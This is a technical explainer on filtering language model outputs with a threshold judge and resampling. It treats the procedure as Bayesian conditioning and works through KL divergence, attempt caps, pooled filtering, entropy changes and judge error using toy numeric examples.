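# Filtering a language model's outputs for acceptability as Bayesian conditioning

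## What is an acceptability filter, and what does it filter?

An acceptability filter checks the finished outputs of a language model. It scores each output, discards any that scores below a fixed threshold, and draws new outputs from the model until one passes. The user sees only the output that passes. Developers can use such a filter to keep insults out of generated prose, for example, or to reject database queries that refer to nonexistent tables.

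Filtering changes only which outputs reach the user and how often, not the model's internals. The user receives samples from the model's distribution, conditioned on the output being acceptable.

Models often lose variety in alignment training, the later training that steers a model towards behaviour people want. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites evidence that preference-tuned models give less varied answers to the same prompt than base models do. However, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models probably learn the sameness earlier and that alignment only reveals or magnifies it. The filter removes only the bad outputs, so it provides a baseline for measuring the loss of variety.

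### A language model as a distribution over whole outputs

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the step repeats. One special token marks the end of the output.

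The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way. For an output made of tokens t1, t2, …, tn:

π0(y) = π0(t1) × π0(t2 | t1) × … × π0(end | t1 … tn)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the first token of a two-token output has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.4 given the first, and the end marker has probability 0.9 given both. The whole output has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

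*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) notes that a model that generates text token by token is both a sampler, which produces outputs, and a distribution, which assigns a probability π0(y) to any output y. Most of what follows leaves tokens aside, because the filter applies only to complete outputs.

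The base model, π0, is the pretrained language model before any alignment training. Its probabilities depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out, and on the sampling settings. Many systems drop the least likely tokens at each step before picking one. In that case, π0 has to stand for the distribution after those tokens are dropped, since the outputs being filtered are sampled from that distribution.

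### Where the scores come from

A score can come from a reward model, a classifier or an exact verifier.

A reward model is a second network that turns a text into a single number. Developers usually train it to predict which of two texts a human prefers, so that texts people tend to like get higher numbers (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*).

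A classifier estimates whether a text belongs to some category. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) built a toxicity classifier by training a network on online comments to predict the fraction of annotators who had called each comment toxic. On Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic.

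Exact verifiers work when a program can determine whether an output is acceptable, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution. They score each output 1 or 0, so no threshold is needed.

Whatever the source of the score, the threshold turns it into a yes or a no: b(y) = 1 if the score of y reaches the threshold, and b(y) = 0 otherwise. The outputs with b(y) = 1 make up the acceptability event, so "acceptable" here means only that the score was high enough. The event includes rude outputs that a toxicity classifier misses and excludes harmless ones that it wrongly flags. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes whether a completion is acceptable, which depends on what the user actually wanted, from the probability that it is acceptable. What the user wanted is hidden, so a system can work only with the probability.

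### The resampling loop

With b in hand, the procedure is short:

1. Draw a complete output y from the base model.
2. Compute b(y).
3. If b(y) = 1, return y. If b(y) = 0, discard y and go back to step 1.

Every pass through the loop starts afresh. The base model receives the same prompt as before and no information about the outputs already discarded.

This is called threshold rejection sampling. The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a statistician who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and keeps only the draws that pass a check. The same work notes that the term is also used in fine-tuning, which causes some confusion. There it usually means generating many completions, keeping those that a reward model scores highest, and then training the model on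 them. This training changes the model's weights, whereas the loop above leaves the model unchanged.

How long the loop runs depends on the pass rate, Z, which is the probability that a single draw from the base model is acceptable:

Z = Σ π0(y) b(y), summed over all outputs y

The loop needs 1/Z draws on average, which is two draws at a pass rate of one half and a hundred at a pass rate of one in a hundred. If no output can pass, the loop never ends, so Z must be greater than zero.

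Practical filters therefore tend to limit the number of attempts. Welbl and colleagues drew up to four continuations per prompt and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If all four failed, the system returned the least toxic one. They measured the effect with Perspective API, which the filter did not use, by counting how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Filtering reduced this frequency from 0.44 to 0.05 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 for toxic prompts. The system only approximates the loop, because it still returns a failing output when all four attempts fail.

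### Five outputs and a threshold

A real model spreads its probability over an unlimited number of strings, but a model with five possible outputs is enough to show the arithmetic. The base probabilities below come from a toy example in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), in which the first three outputs are valid and the last two are not. The scores are illustrative, and a threshold of 0.6 separates the valid outputs from the invalid ones.

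| Output | Base probability π0(y) | Score | b(y) | Filtered probability p*(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C pass, so the pass rate is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50. Dividing each of their base probabilities by 0.50 gives the last column, which again sums to 1. This is the filtered distribution, p*. Kim and colleagues call it the gold model, and Dymetman calls it the filtered model.

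The filter removes the base model's two most likely outputs. Among the rest, B was 2.2 times as likely as A before filtering and still is afterwards. A has the highest score but remains the least likely of the three, because the filter only checks whether a score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would change nothing. Raising it to 0.75 would remove B, cut the pass rate to 0.28, and leave A with a probability of about 0.36 and C with about 0.64.

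Best-of-K sampling, a close relative of the filter, draws a fixed number of outputs, K, and returns the one with the best score. It can be useful, but it does not sample from p*. With K = 2, it returns the five outputs with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.27, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.06. C is now more likely than B because the ranking of scores matters. Best-of-K also still returns D or E one time in four, whenever both draws fail.

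### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The division by 0.50 in the example is an instance of conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the definition with mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the probability that a randomly chosen one died was about 0.009. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and about 1.36 million of these died. The probability of death given that the person was 75 or older was therefore 1.36/16.6, or about 0.082. Conditioning on old age means ignoring everyone under 75 and recomputing the proportions, and the size of the whole population cancels out.

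Filtering outputs follows the same calculation, with outputs in place of people. The hypothesis is "the output is B" and the evidence is "the output is acceptable". Because B is acceptable, the probability that both are true is just the probability of B, 0.22. The evidence has probability 0.50, so the probability of B given that the output is acceptable is 0.22/0.50 = 0.44. D is unacceptable, so its conditional probability is zero.

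Bayes' rule rewrites the same definition in a form that separates what came before the evidence from what the evidence adds:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability after seeing the evidence. P(E | H), slightly misleadingly called the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

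For the filter, the prior is the base model's probability π0(y). The likelihood is the probability that an output is acceptable given that it is y. With a fixed scorer and a fixed threshold there is no uncertainty about that, so the likelihood is b(y), either 1 or 0. The probability of the evidence is the pass rate. Substituting these gives the central formula:

p*(y) = π0(y) b(y) / Z

Kim and colleagues show that the resampling loop returns outputs with exactly these probabilities.

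The filter is Bayesian only in its arithmetic, which combines a prior over outputs with a likelihood of 1 or 0 to give a posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents conditioning as something rationality requires of anyone who acquires new evidence, but the filter works without anyone acquiring evidence or revising a belief.

### KL divergence and its two directions

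Comparing p* with the base model, or with a model that someone has trained to imitate p*, takes a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The standard choice in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

This quantity is the average, weighted by q, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's two probabilities. Outputs with zero probability under q contribute nothing. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

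In the five-output example, filtering doubled the probability of each acceptable output. The ratio p*/π0 is therefore 2 for each of them, and KL(p*‖π0) is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. In general, the divergence is −log Z, so it is small when the filter rejects little and large when it rejects nearly everything.

Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite. KL(π0‖p*) averages the log of π0/p* under the base model, which puts half its probability on D and E, where p* is zero and the ratio is infinite. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

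When a model π is trained to match a target p, KL(p‖π) is called the forward KL and KL(π‖p) the reverse KL. Two of Dymetman's hypothetical models show how much the choice between them matters. The first, the leaky model, distributes 93% of its probability in proportion to p* and leaks the other 7% to D and E. The second always outputs A.

| Model π | Forward KL(p*‖π) | Reverse KL(π‖p*) |
|---|---|---|
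| Base model | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | infinite |
| Leaky model | log (1/0.93) ≈ 0.07 | infinite |
| Always A | infinite | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |

Forward KL is infinite when the trained model gives zero probability to something the target would produce. The model that always writes A has infinite forward KL because it never produces B or C, which together make up 80% of the filtered distribution. The leaky model is very close to p* by this measure. Reverse KL is infinite when the trained model produces anything the target rules out, however rarely. The model that always writes A is the only one of the three with a finite reverse KL.

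## Why does resampling until an output passes keep the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs?

In each round, the chance of returning a given acceptable output equals its base probability. A failed round returns nothing and leads to another round with the same chances. Failures therefore delay all acceptable outputs equally and leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

### Summing over the failed draws

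The loop can return a given output y on its first draw, or after one failure, or after two, and so on. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. For the loop to return y after exactly n failures, the base model must produce n unacceptable outputs in a row, each with probability 1 − Z, and then produce y, which must pass:

P(n failures, then y) = (1 − Z)^n × π0(y) b(y)

The probabilities multiply because the draws are independent. The factor π0(y) b(y) is the same for every n, so it comes out of the sum:

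P(loop returns y) = π0(y) b(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …]

The bracket holds a geometric series. Call its sum S. Everything after the leading 1 is S again, multiplied by 1 − Z, so S = 1 + (1 − Z)S, which gives S = 1/Z. Hence:

P(loop returns y) = π0(y) b(y) / Z = p*(y)

In the five-output example the pass rate is 0.50. The loop returns B on the first draw with probability 0.22, on the second with probability 0.11, on the third with probability 0.055, and so on, and these terms add up to 0.44. For D and E every term is zero. Whenever Z is above zero, the probabilities p*(y) sum to 1 over all outputs, so the loop eventually stops with probability 1, although no fixed number of draws guarantees it.

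Kim and colleagues get the same formula from a general theorem about rejection sampling. If a sampler accepts each draw y with probability r(y), the outputs it returns follow a distribution proportional to π0(y) r(y). The filter is the case where r(y) is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for all others.

### One divisor for every acceptable output

Take two acceptable outputs, y and y′. The filter divides both of their base probabilities by the same Z, so Z cancels from the ratio:

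p*(y) / p*(y′) = π0(y) / π0(y′)

A is 0.10/0.22 = 0.45 times as likely as B before filtering, and 0.20/0.44 = 0.45 times as likely afterwards.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer when written for ratios. The posterior ratio of two hypotheses equals their prior ratio multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. Every acceptable output is certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio of any two is 1, and their posterior ratio equals their prior ratio. Learning only that an output passed rules out D and E but gives no reason to shift probability between A and B.

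Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes, one naming South America and the other Africa. If both satisfy the constraint and the base model makes the first 100 times as likely as the second, it is still 100 times as likely after filtering. They conclude that the filter does not distort the base model's knowledge over acceptable outputs. But if a base model favoured the false sentence by 100 to 1, and the filter checked only for insults, the filtered model would also favour it by 100 to 1.

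Many procedures produce only acceptable outputs. Lipkin and colleagues treat the preserved ratios as what separates proper conditioning from the rest.

### What best-of-2 and a lower temperature do to the ratio

Best-of-2 sampling returns A whenever at least one draw is A, which has probability 1 − 0.90² = 0.19. It returns B when at least one draw is B and neither is A or C, which both score higher than B. This has probability 0.72² − 0.50² ≈ 0.27. The ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 0.45 to 0.71 because A has the higher score.

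Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens a distribution. Halving it over whole outputs squares every probability and renormalizes. The ratio of A to B then falls from 0.45 to 0.45² ≈ 0.21, because B was already more likely than A in the base model. This change doesn't depend on the scores. D and E are the most likely outputs in the base model, so their probabilities rise from 0.25 to 0.29 each, and the share of acceptable outputs drops from 0.50 to 0.42.

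Sampling software normally applies temperature to each token in turn, which is different from applying it to the probabilities of whole outputs. Suppose a model starts with either of two tokens with equal probability. After one of them it chooses between two equally likely endings, and after the other only one ending is possible. The three outputs have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Halving the temperature for whole outputs squares and renormalizes these probabilities, giving 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Halving it token by token leaves them unchanged, because at each step the possible tokens are equally likely or there is only one.

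Best-of-2 and the lower temperature are also forms of conditioning. In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) showed that one distribution can arise from another by conditioning on some event whenever there is a fixed number c such that no outcome's new probability exceeds c times its old one. The event may involve more than the outcomes themselves, such as a coin toss or a further draw. The filter meets this requirement with c = 1/Z, and best-of-2 meets it with c = 2, since it can at most double an output's probability. Squaring also meets it.

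Best-of-2 sampling returns each output with the probability that it is the first of two draws, given that the first draw beats the second. A coin toss settles ties between identical outputs. Squaring the output probabilities and renormalizing them gives the probability that each output is the first draw, given that an independent second draw produces the same output.

| Procedure | Evidence about the output | Likelihood for A | Likelihood for B | Ratio of A to B afterwards |
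|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | It is acceptable | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-2 | It beats a second draw | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Half the temperature | A second draw matches it | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

So conditioning does not by itself preserve the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. Filtering preserves them because it conditions on whether an output belongs to a fixed set, and every output in that set is certain to pass. Graded rewards, discussed in the section on KL-penalized fine-tuning, also give acceptable outputs unequal likelihoods.

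### The closest fully acceptable distribution

A distribution q is fully acceptable if it gives no probability to unacceptable outputs. Infinitely many distributions meet this condition, including the filtered distribution p* and that of a model that always writes A. Of these, p* is the closest to the base model π0, as measured by KL(q‖π0).

The proof, which Kim and colleagues and Dymetman both give, takes a few lines. Let q be any fully acceptable distribution. Wherever q(y) is above zero, y is acceptable, so π0(y) = Z p*(y). Substitute this into the logarithm:

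log [q(y) / π0(y)] = log [q(y) / p*(y)] − log Z

Now average both sides under q. The term −log Z is a constant and comes through unchanged:

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p*) − log Z

Only KL(q‖p*) depends on the choice of q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p*. The minimum is therefore −log Z, and p* alone attains it. (If q uses an output that the base model can never produce, both divergences are infinite and q is out of the running.)

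Four fully acceptable distributions from the example show how the two parts add up. The constant is −log 0.50, or about 0.69.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | KL(q‖p*) | KL(q‖π0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 (filtered) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (uniform) | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 (A takes everything D and E lose) | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The other direction, KL(π0‖q), cannot rank the candidates, because it is infinite for every one of them.

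The minimizer is called the I-projection, a term from Csiszar (1975), *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. "I-divergence" is another term for KL divergence, and the I-projection of a distribution onto a set is the member of the set with the smallest divergence from it. Csiszar derives uniqueness from convexity. If two different fully acceptable distributions tied for closest, their average would also be fully acceptable and would be closer than either, so neither could have been the closest.

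He also points out a likeness to Pythagoras' theorem. Since −log Z equals KL(p*‖π0), the identity above reads:

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖π0)

KL divergence plays the role of squared distance, and p* is the foot of the perpendicular from the base model to the set of fully acceptable distributions. Csiszar warns that this analogy has limits, and he constructs a set defined by infinitely many linear constraints for which the equality fails. The short proof above shows that the equality holds for an acceptability filter.

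Any other method that never produces an unacceptable output, including fine-tuning, must also give a distribution with a KL divergence of at least −log Z from the base model. This minimum can be large. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, write texts of 30 tokens and accepted only those that contained the word "amazing". About 0.23% did, so the minimum was about 6.1. In another experiment, GPT-2 continued stories with gloomy openings, and a story passed if an emotion classifier gave its last sentence a probability of "joy" above 0.98. The pass rate was 0.5%, so the minimum was about 5.3.

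### Conditioning as minimal change

Statisticians and philosophers knew long before language models that conditioning changes a distribution as little as the evidence allows. Much of the older discussion concerns a generalization of conditioning proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey's rule sorts the outcomes into groups, assigns each group a new total probability, and rescales the probabilities within each group to match that total.

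Diaconis and Zabell give the example of four defendants who are equally likely to be the thief. Evidence then raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 0.8. Two of the defendants are left-handed, so each of them has a probability of 0.4, and the other two have 0.1 each. The ratio of probabilities within each pair stays at 1. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one group receives all the probability, as the acceptable outputs do in a filter.

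Diaconis and Zabell use the term "mechanical updating" for fixing the group totals and then picking the closest distribution that has them. They cite several writers who had used this idea to justify Jeffrey's rule, including P. M. Williams, whose 1980 paper connects Bayesian conditioning with a principle of minimum information.

The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* gives a different proof of the KL version. Merging outcomes into groups cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the full distributions is therefore at least the divergence between their group totals, and the two are equal when one distribution is the other rescaled within each group. For the filter, the groups are the acceptable and unacceptable outputs, whose totals are Z and 1 − Z before filtering and 1 and 0 after. The divergence of the filtered totals from the original ones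 is 1 × log(1/Z), which is again −log Z.

p* is the closest distribution under other measures besides KL divergence. Diaconis and Zabell show that Jeffrey's rule also gives the closest distribution under Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, and under variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The closest distribution is unique under KL divergence and Hellinger distance, but variation distance allows ties. In the example, the filtered distribution is at a variation distance of 0.50 from the base model. The distribution in the table that gives A all the probability lost by D and E is at the same distance, although it makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. The two tie because variation distance depends on how much probability moved, regardless of how it was divided among the acceptable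 outputs.

KL divergence and variation distance can pick different distributions when evidence fixes the totals for two overlapping groupings at once. In such cases, Diaconis and Zabell advise considerable caution about any claim that one measure is the only correct choice. This disagreement doesn't arise for an acceptability filter, because it uses a single grouping.

One philosophical objection to conditioning does not apply to the filter. Diaconis and Zabell quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that learning a fact might, for psychological reasons, alter a person's whole system of beliefs. Whether a person's old ratios still hold therefore has to be judged case by case. The resampling loop provably keeps the ratios, because a rejected draw changes neither the model's weights nor the prompt.

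### What has to hold for the result to be exact

The proof relies on three conditions: independent draws from one distribution, a fixed judge, and no cap on the number of attempts.

A system breaks the first condition if it shows the model its rejected attempt and asks for something better, or if it raises the temperature after each failure. Later draws then come from a different distribution, with different ratios. An implementation can also reuse the same random seed by mistake, which makes the loop repeat the same failure forever. The draws don't have to be fully independent, though. A sampler can exclude outputs it has already rejected, as some of the faster exact samplers do with tokens, because this doesn't change the ratios among acceptable outputs.

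Rewording the prompt to raise the pass rate gives the accepted texts the relative probabilities of the model under the new prompt. Kim and colleagues tried instructions such as a request that the next sentence contain "amazing". Resampling still guaranteed the word, but the accepted texts tended to use it early and to stay generic. When the researchers resampled from a model they had trained to approximate p*, the word appeared in various positions and the texts discussed specific topics. Resampling preserves the relative probabilities of whatever distribution it draws from, so the result is p* only if those match the base model's.

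A fixed judge gives each output the same verdict on every attempt, as the emotion classifier does with its threshold of 0.98. A judge that starts strict and then relaxes is not fixed, and it can change the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. Suppose the threshold in the five-output example is 0.75 for the first draw and 0.6 for all later ones. A and C can then pass on any draw, but B can pass only from the second draw on. The loop returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44, and the ratio of A to B rises to 0.77. Judges that compare outputs with each other, for instance by passing the better half of each batch, also fail to keep the ratios, because the verdict on an output depends on what else the model produced.

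An inconsistent human rater is a milder case. If the rater approves A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time, deciding independently each time, the general theorem applies with r(A) = 0.9 and r(B) = 0.6. The ratio of A to B rises from 0.45 to 0.45 × 1.5, or about 0.68. Resampling still samples exactly from a target distribution, but that distribution now weights each output's original probability by its approval rate.

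### How many draws the loop needs

The loop always makes one draw. With probability 1 − Z, that draw fails and the loop starts over. The average number of draws, M, therefore satisfies M = 1 + (1 − Z)M, so M = 1/Z.

Since KL(p*‖π0) = −log Z, the average number of draws per accepted output can also be written as e^KL(p*‖π0). Lipkin and colleagues state this relation for sampling single tokens, and the same arithmetic holds for whole outputs. The average therefore grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the base model. It is about 435 draws for the "amazing" texts and about 200 for the joyful endings. Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts from the base model in each experiment to collect a few thousand samples from p*.

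The number of draws until an output passes has a long tail. At a pass rate of 0.05, the mean is 20 draws. About half of all runs finish within 14, but one in a hundred takes more than 90.

Lipkin and colleagues point out that running the loop once and dividing one by the number of draws gives a biased estimate of the pass rate. At a true pass rate of 0.05, the estimate averages about 0.16, because runs that happen to pass early give very high estimates. They correct this by running the loop a second time and estimating the pass rate as 1/(n − 1), where n is the total number of draws across both runs. This estimate is correct on average.

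### What a cap on attempts changes

A practical system stops after N failed attempts and returns a fallback. All N draws fail with probability (1 − Z)^N, so this is the share of requests that end in the fallback. With a pass rate Z of 0.05 and a cap of 20 attempts, that share is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An uncapped loop would need 20 draws on average at this pass rate. For any small pass rate, a cap set at the average leaves a little over a third of requests without an acceptable output.

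| Pass rate | Average draws without a cap | Fallback share, cap of 4 | Cap of 20 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Stopping the geometric series after N terms gives the distribution of what the user receives:

P(user receives y) = [1 − (1 − Z)^N] × p*(y) + (1 − Z)^N × f(y)

Here f(y) is the probability that the fallback is y. The cap scales down the probabilities of all acceptable outputs by the same factor, so the cap alone preserves their ratios. Any distortion comes from the fallback. If the fallback is an error message, the outputs that get through still follow p* exactly. If it is a stock answer that the model might also have written, that answer becomes too common. If it is the least bad of the rejected outputs, as in the filter of Welbl and colleagues, the filter can return unacceptable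 outputs.

In return, the cap saves computation. At a pass rate of 0.05, a cap of 20 draws reduces the average number of draws from 20 to about 13.

### Filtering per prompt and filtering a pool

The notation so far omits the prompt, but the pass rate depends on it. A model may almost always give an acceptable answer to a request for a poem about spring, but almost never to a hard mathematical problem. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to prove theorems, therefore defines a separate filtered distribution and a separate pass rate, Z_x, for each prompt x.

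Developers often filter in another way. They take a collection of prompts, draw the same number of outputs for each, pool all the pairs of prompt and output, and delete the pairs that fail. For any one prompt, the surviving outputs still follow that prompt's filtered distribution. The mix of prompts, however, has changed. If a prompt made up a share d(x) of the collection, its share of the surviving pairs is on average:

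d(x) Z_x / Z̄

where Z̄ is the pass rate of the whole pool, the average of Z_x over the prompts. Prompts that the base model handles well become more common and difficult ones become rarer.

If two prompts are equally common and have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, running the loop on each until an output passes keeps the mix of prompts at 50 to 50. Pooled filtering changes it to 90 to 10. Capping the number of attempts gives a mix between these two. With up to four attempts per prompt, and prompts that fail all four left out, it is about 74 to 26. Pooled filtering would drop a prompt with a pass rate of zero unnoticed, while the uncapped loop would run on it forever.

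The pool needs fewer draws than the loop because most of the pairs it keeps come from the easy prompt, which is also why it is skewed. It uses an average of 1/Z̄ draws for each pair it keeps, which is two in this example. The loop needs an average of 1.1 draws for the easy prompt and 10 for the hard one, or about 5.6 per accepted output.

Pooled filtering is also exact conditioning, but over pairs of prompt and output. It preserves the relative probability of any two acceptable pairs, even if their prompts differ, whereas the per-prompt loop preserves ratios only between outputs for the same prompt. The right choice depends on whether filtering should be allowed to change the mix of prompts. It should not when users choose the prompts, because the system has to answer the question it was asked.

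The difference matters most when the surviving pairs become training data. A model that could match every prompt's filtered distribution perfectly would reach the same result from either mix, but a real model can't match them all, and a pooled dataset gives more weight to the easy prompts. The training objective of Kruszewski and colleagues avoids this by averaging over prompts as they occur in the original collection. In theorem proving, the hard prompts are the valuable ones, since the base model may rarely find any proof of some theorems. Developers who prefer a fixed dataset can get the same balance by keeping an equal number of passing outputs for every prompt, though the hard prompts will need many more draws.

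## What does the filter change, and what happens when its judge is wrong?

The filter preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two acceptable outputs. But developers and users usually care about kinds of output, such as replies that open with an apology or texts in a particular dialect. The filter changes the proportions of these kinds because it removes a larger share of some than of others.

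### How a group's share changes

Let G be any set of outputs, and let Z_G be its own pass rate, the probability that an output is acceptable given that it belongs to G. The base model produces an acceptable member of G with probability π0(G) × Z_G. Dividing by the overall pass rate gives the group's share after filtering:

p*(G) = π0(G) × Z_G / Z

Suppose a model opens half of its replies with "Sure" and half with "Well", and that 90% of the "Sure" replies pass the filter but only 30% of the "Well" replies do. The overall pass rate is 0.60. Among the replies that pass, the share of "Sure" rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.6, or 75%, and the share of "Well" falls to 25% because more of the "Well" replies fail.

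Filtering can multiply a group's share of the outputs by at most 1/Z, where Z is the overall pass rate, but it can also reduce that share to zero. If Z is 0.98, no group's share can rise by more than about 2% of its original value, yet a dialect that makes up 2% of the base model's outputs could disappear completely. A high pass rate is therefore no evidence that the filter preserves small groups.

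The filter can change how common a group of outputs is even if nobody had that group in mind when building the judge. Suppose each sentence has an independent 1% chance of containing something that makes the whole output fail. Then texts of ten sentences pass 90% of the time, and texts of a hundred sentences pass 37% of the time. If the two lengths are equally common before filtering, long texts make up 29% of what passes, though nobody asked for shorter texts. In general, filtering changes the average of any numerical feature of the outputs by that feature's covariance with passing, divided by Z.

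### Entropy can fall or rise

Entropy is a common measure of variety:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero for a model that always writes the same text, and log n for a model that chooses evenly among n texts. In the five-output example, filtering lowers entropy from 1.57 to 1.05 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), which is equivalent to going from 4.8 equally likely outputs to 2.9.

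Filtering can also raise entropy. If a model writes one bad text 90% of the time and two good ones 5% of the time each, its entropy is 0.39 nats. Filtering out the bad text leaves the good ones at 50% each, which raises the entropy to 0.69 nats.

Splitting the base model's entropy into three parts explains both cases:

H(π0) = h(Z) + Z × H(p*) + (1 − Z) × H(rejected)

Here h(Z) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail verdict, and H(rejected) is the entropy of the base model's distribution over unacceptable outputs. Filtering raises entropy when the base model mostly produces a few stock failures but its good outputs are varied. It lowers entropy when the failures are varied, as D and E are. No term in the sum is negative, so H(p*) can't exceed H(π0)/Z, and a filter that rarely rejects can't add much variety. Some of the base model's variety consisted of bad outputs, so a drop in entropy is not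 in itself a sign of damage.

### A judge that makes mistakes

So far, "acceptable" has meant only that a score reached a threshold. In this section, an output is good if it meets the developers' actual requirement and bad if it doesn't. A judge that passes output y with probability s(y) multiplies the ratio of y's probability to that of y′ by s(y)/s(y′), as the inconsistent rater in the previous section did. With a fixed judge, s(y) is always 0 or 1, and errors remove some good outputs and let some bad ones through. For a group of outputs, s is the group's pass rate, which can fall between 0 and 1, and the rule for shares applies.

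If a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, passing multiplies the odds that an output is good by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The share of passed outputs that are good therefore also depends on the odds before filtering.

| Good outputs in the base model | Good outputs among those that pass | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 90.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 51% | 5.4 |
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 |

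So the same judge is reliable on easy prompts and little better than a coin toss on hard ones. Resampling makes this worse than a single check would, because the judge gets another chance to err after every rejection. If a prompt has no good outputs, this judge still accepts a bad one after ten draws on average.

After a long run of failures, an output that passes is therefore less likely to be good. Suppose 90% of outputs are good for half of all prompts and 10% are good for the other half. An output that passes on the first draw is good about 90% of the time, but one that passes on the fifth draw is good only about 52% of the time, because almost all prompts that reach a fifth draw are from the second half. Capping the number of attempts limits computation and, if the fallback is safe, also protects users from the judge's errors.

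Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways alignment can fail: choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the chosen target badly. Judge error is the first kind, because the loop still samples exactly from the distribution the judge defines. Running the loop longer therefore doesn't help. A second judge can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two such judges each multiply the odds by 9.5, which raises the 10% case from 51% with one judge to 91% with both. Running the same deterministic classifier twice adds nothing, and classifiers trained on similar data probably share many mistakes.

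There also isn't always a clear standard to measure mistakes against. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects on learning from human preferences in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

### When a stricter threshold selects for error

Raising the threshold may reduce the share of bad outputs among those that pass the filter, depending on how the probability that an output is good varies with its score. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study systems that use an easily computed score to decide which answers to send to an exact but resource-intensive verifier. They write h(r) for the probability that an answer with score r is correct. Among answers that score above a threshold, the share that are correct is the average of h over their scores. If h never falls as the score rises, a stricter threshold can't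 lower that share. They report that this held in their tests on mathematics and programming.

The assumption fails when the highest scores come from the judge's mistakes. In the illustration below, half of the base model's outputs are good, and one output in a thousand, good or bad, triggers a glitch that gives it a near-perfect score. The middle columns show the pass rates of all other outputs.

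| Threshold | Good outputs passing on merit | Bad outputs passing by ordinary error | Good share of all that pass | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 95% | 10% | 90% | 1.9 |
| Strict | 20% | 0.1% | 99% | 9.9 |
| Extreme | 0.01% | 0% | 52% | about 950 |

At the extreme threshold, nearly every output that passes does so because of the glitch, which is unrelated to quality. The filter discards more than 99.8% of the outputs, and the ones it keeps are hardly better than unfiltered text.

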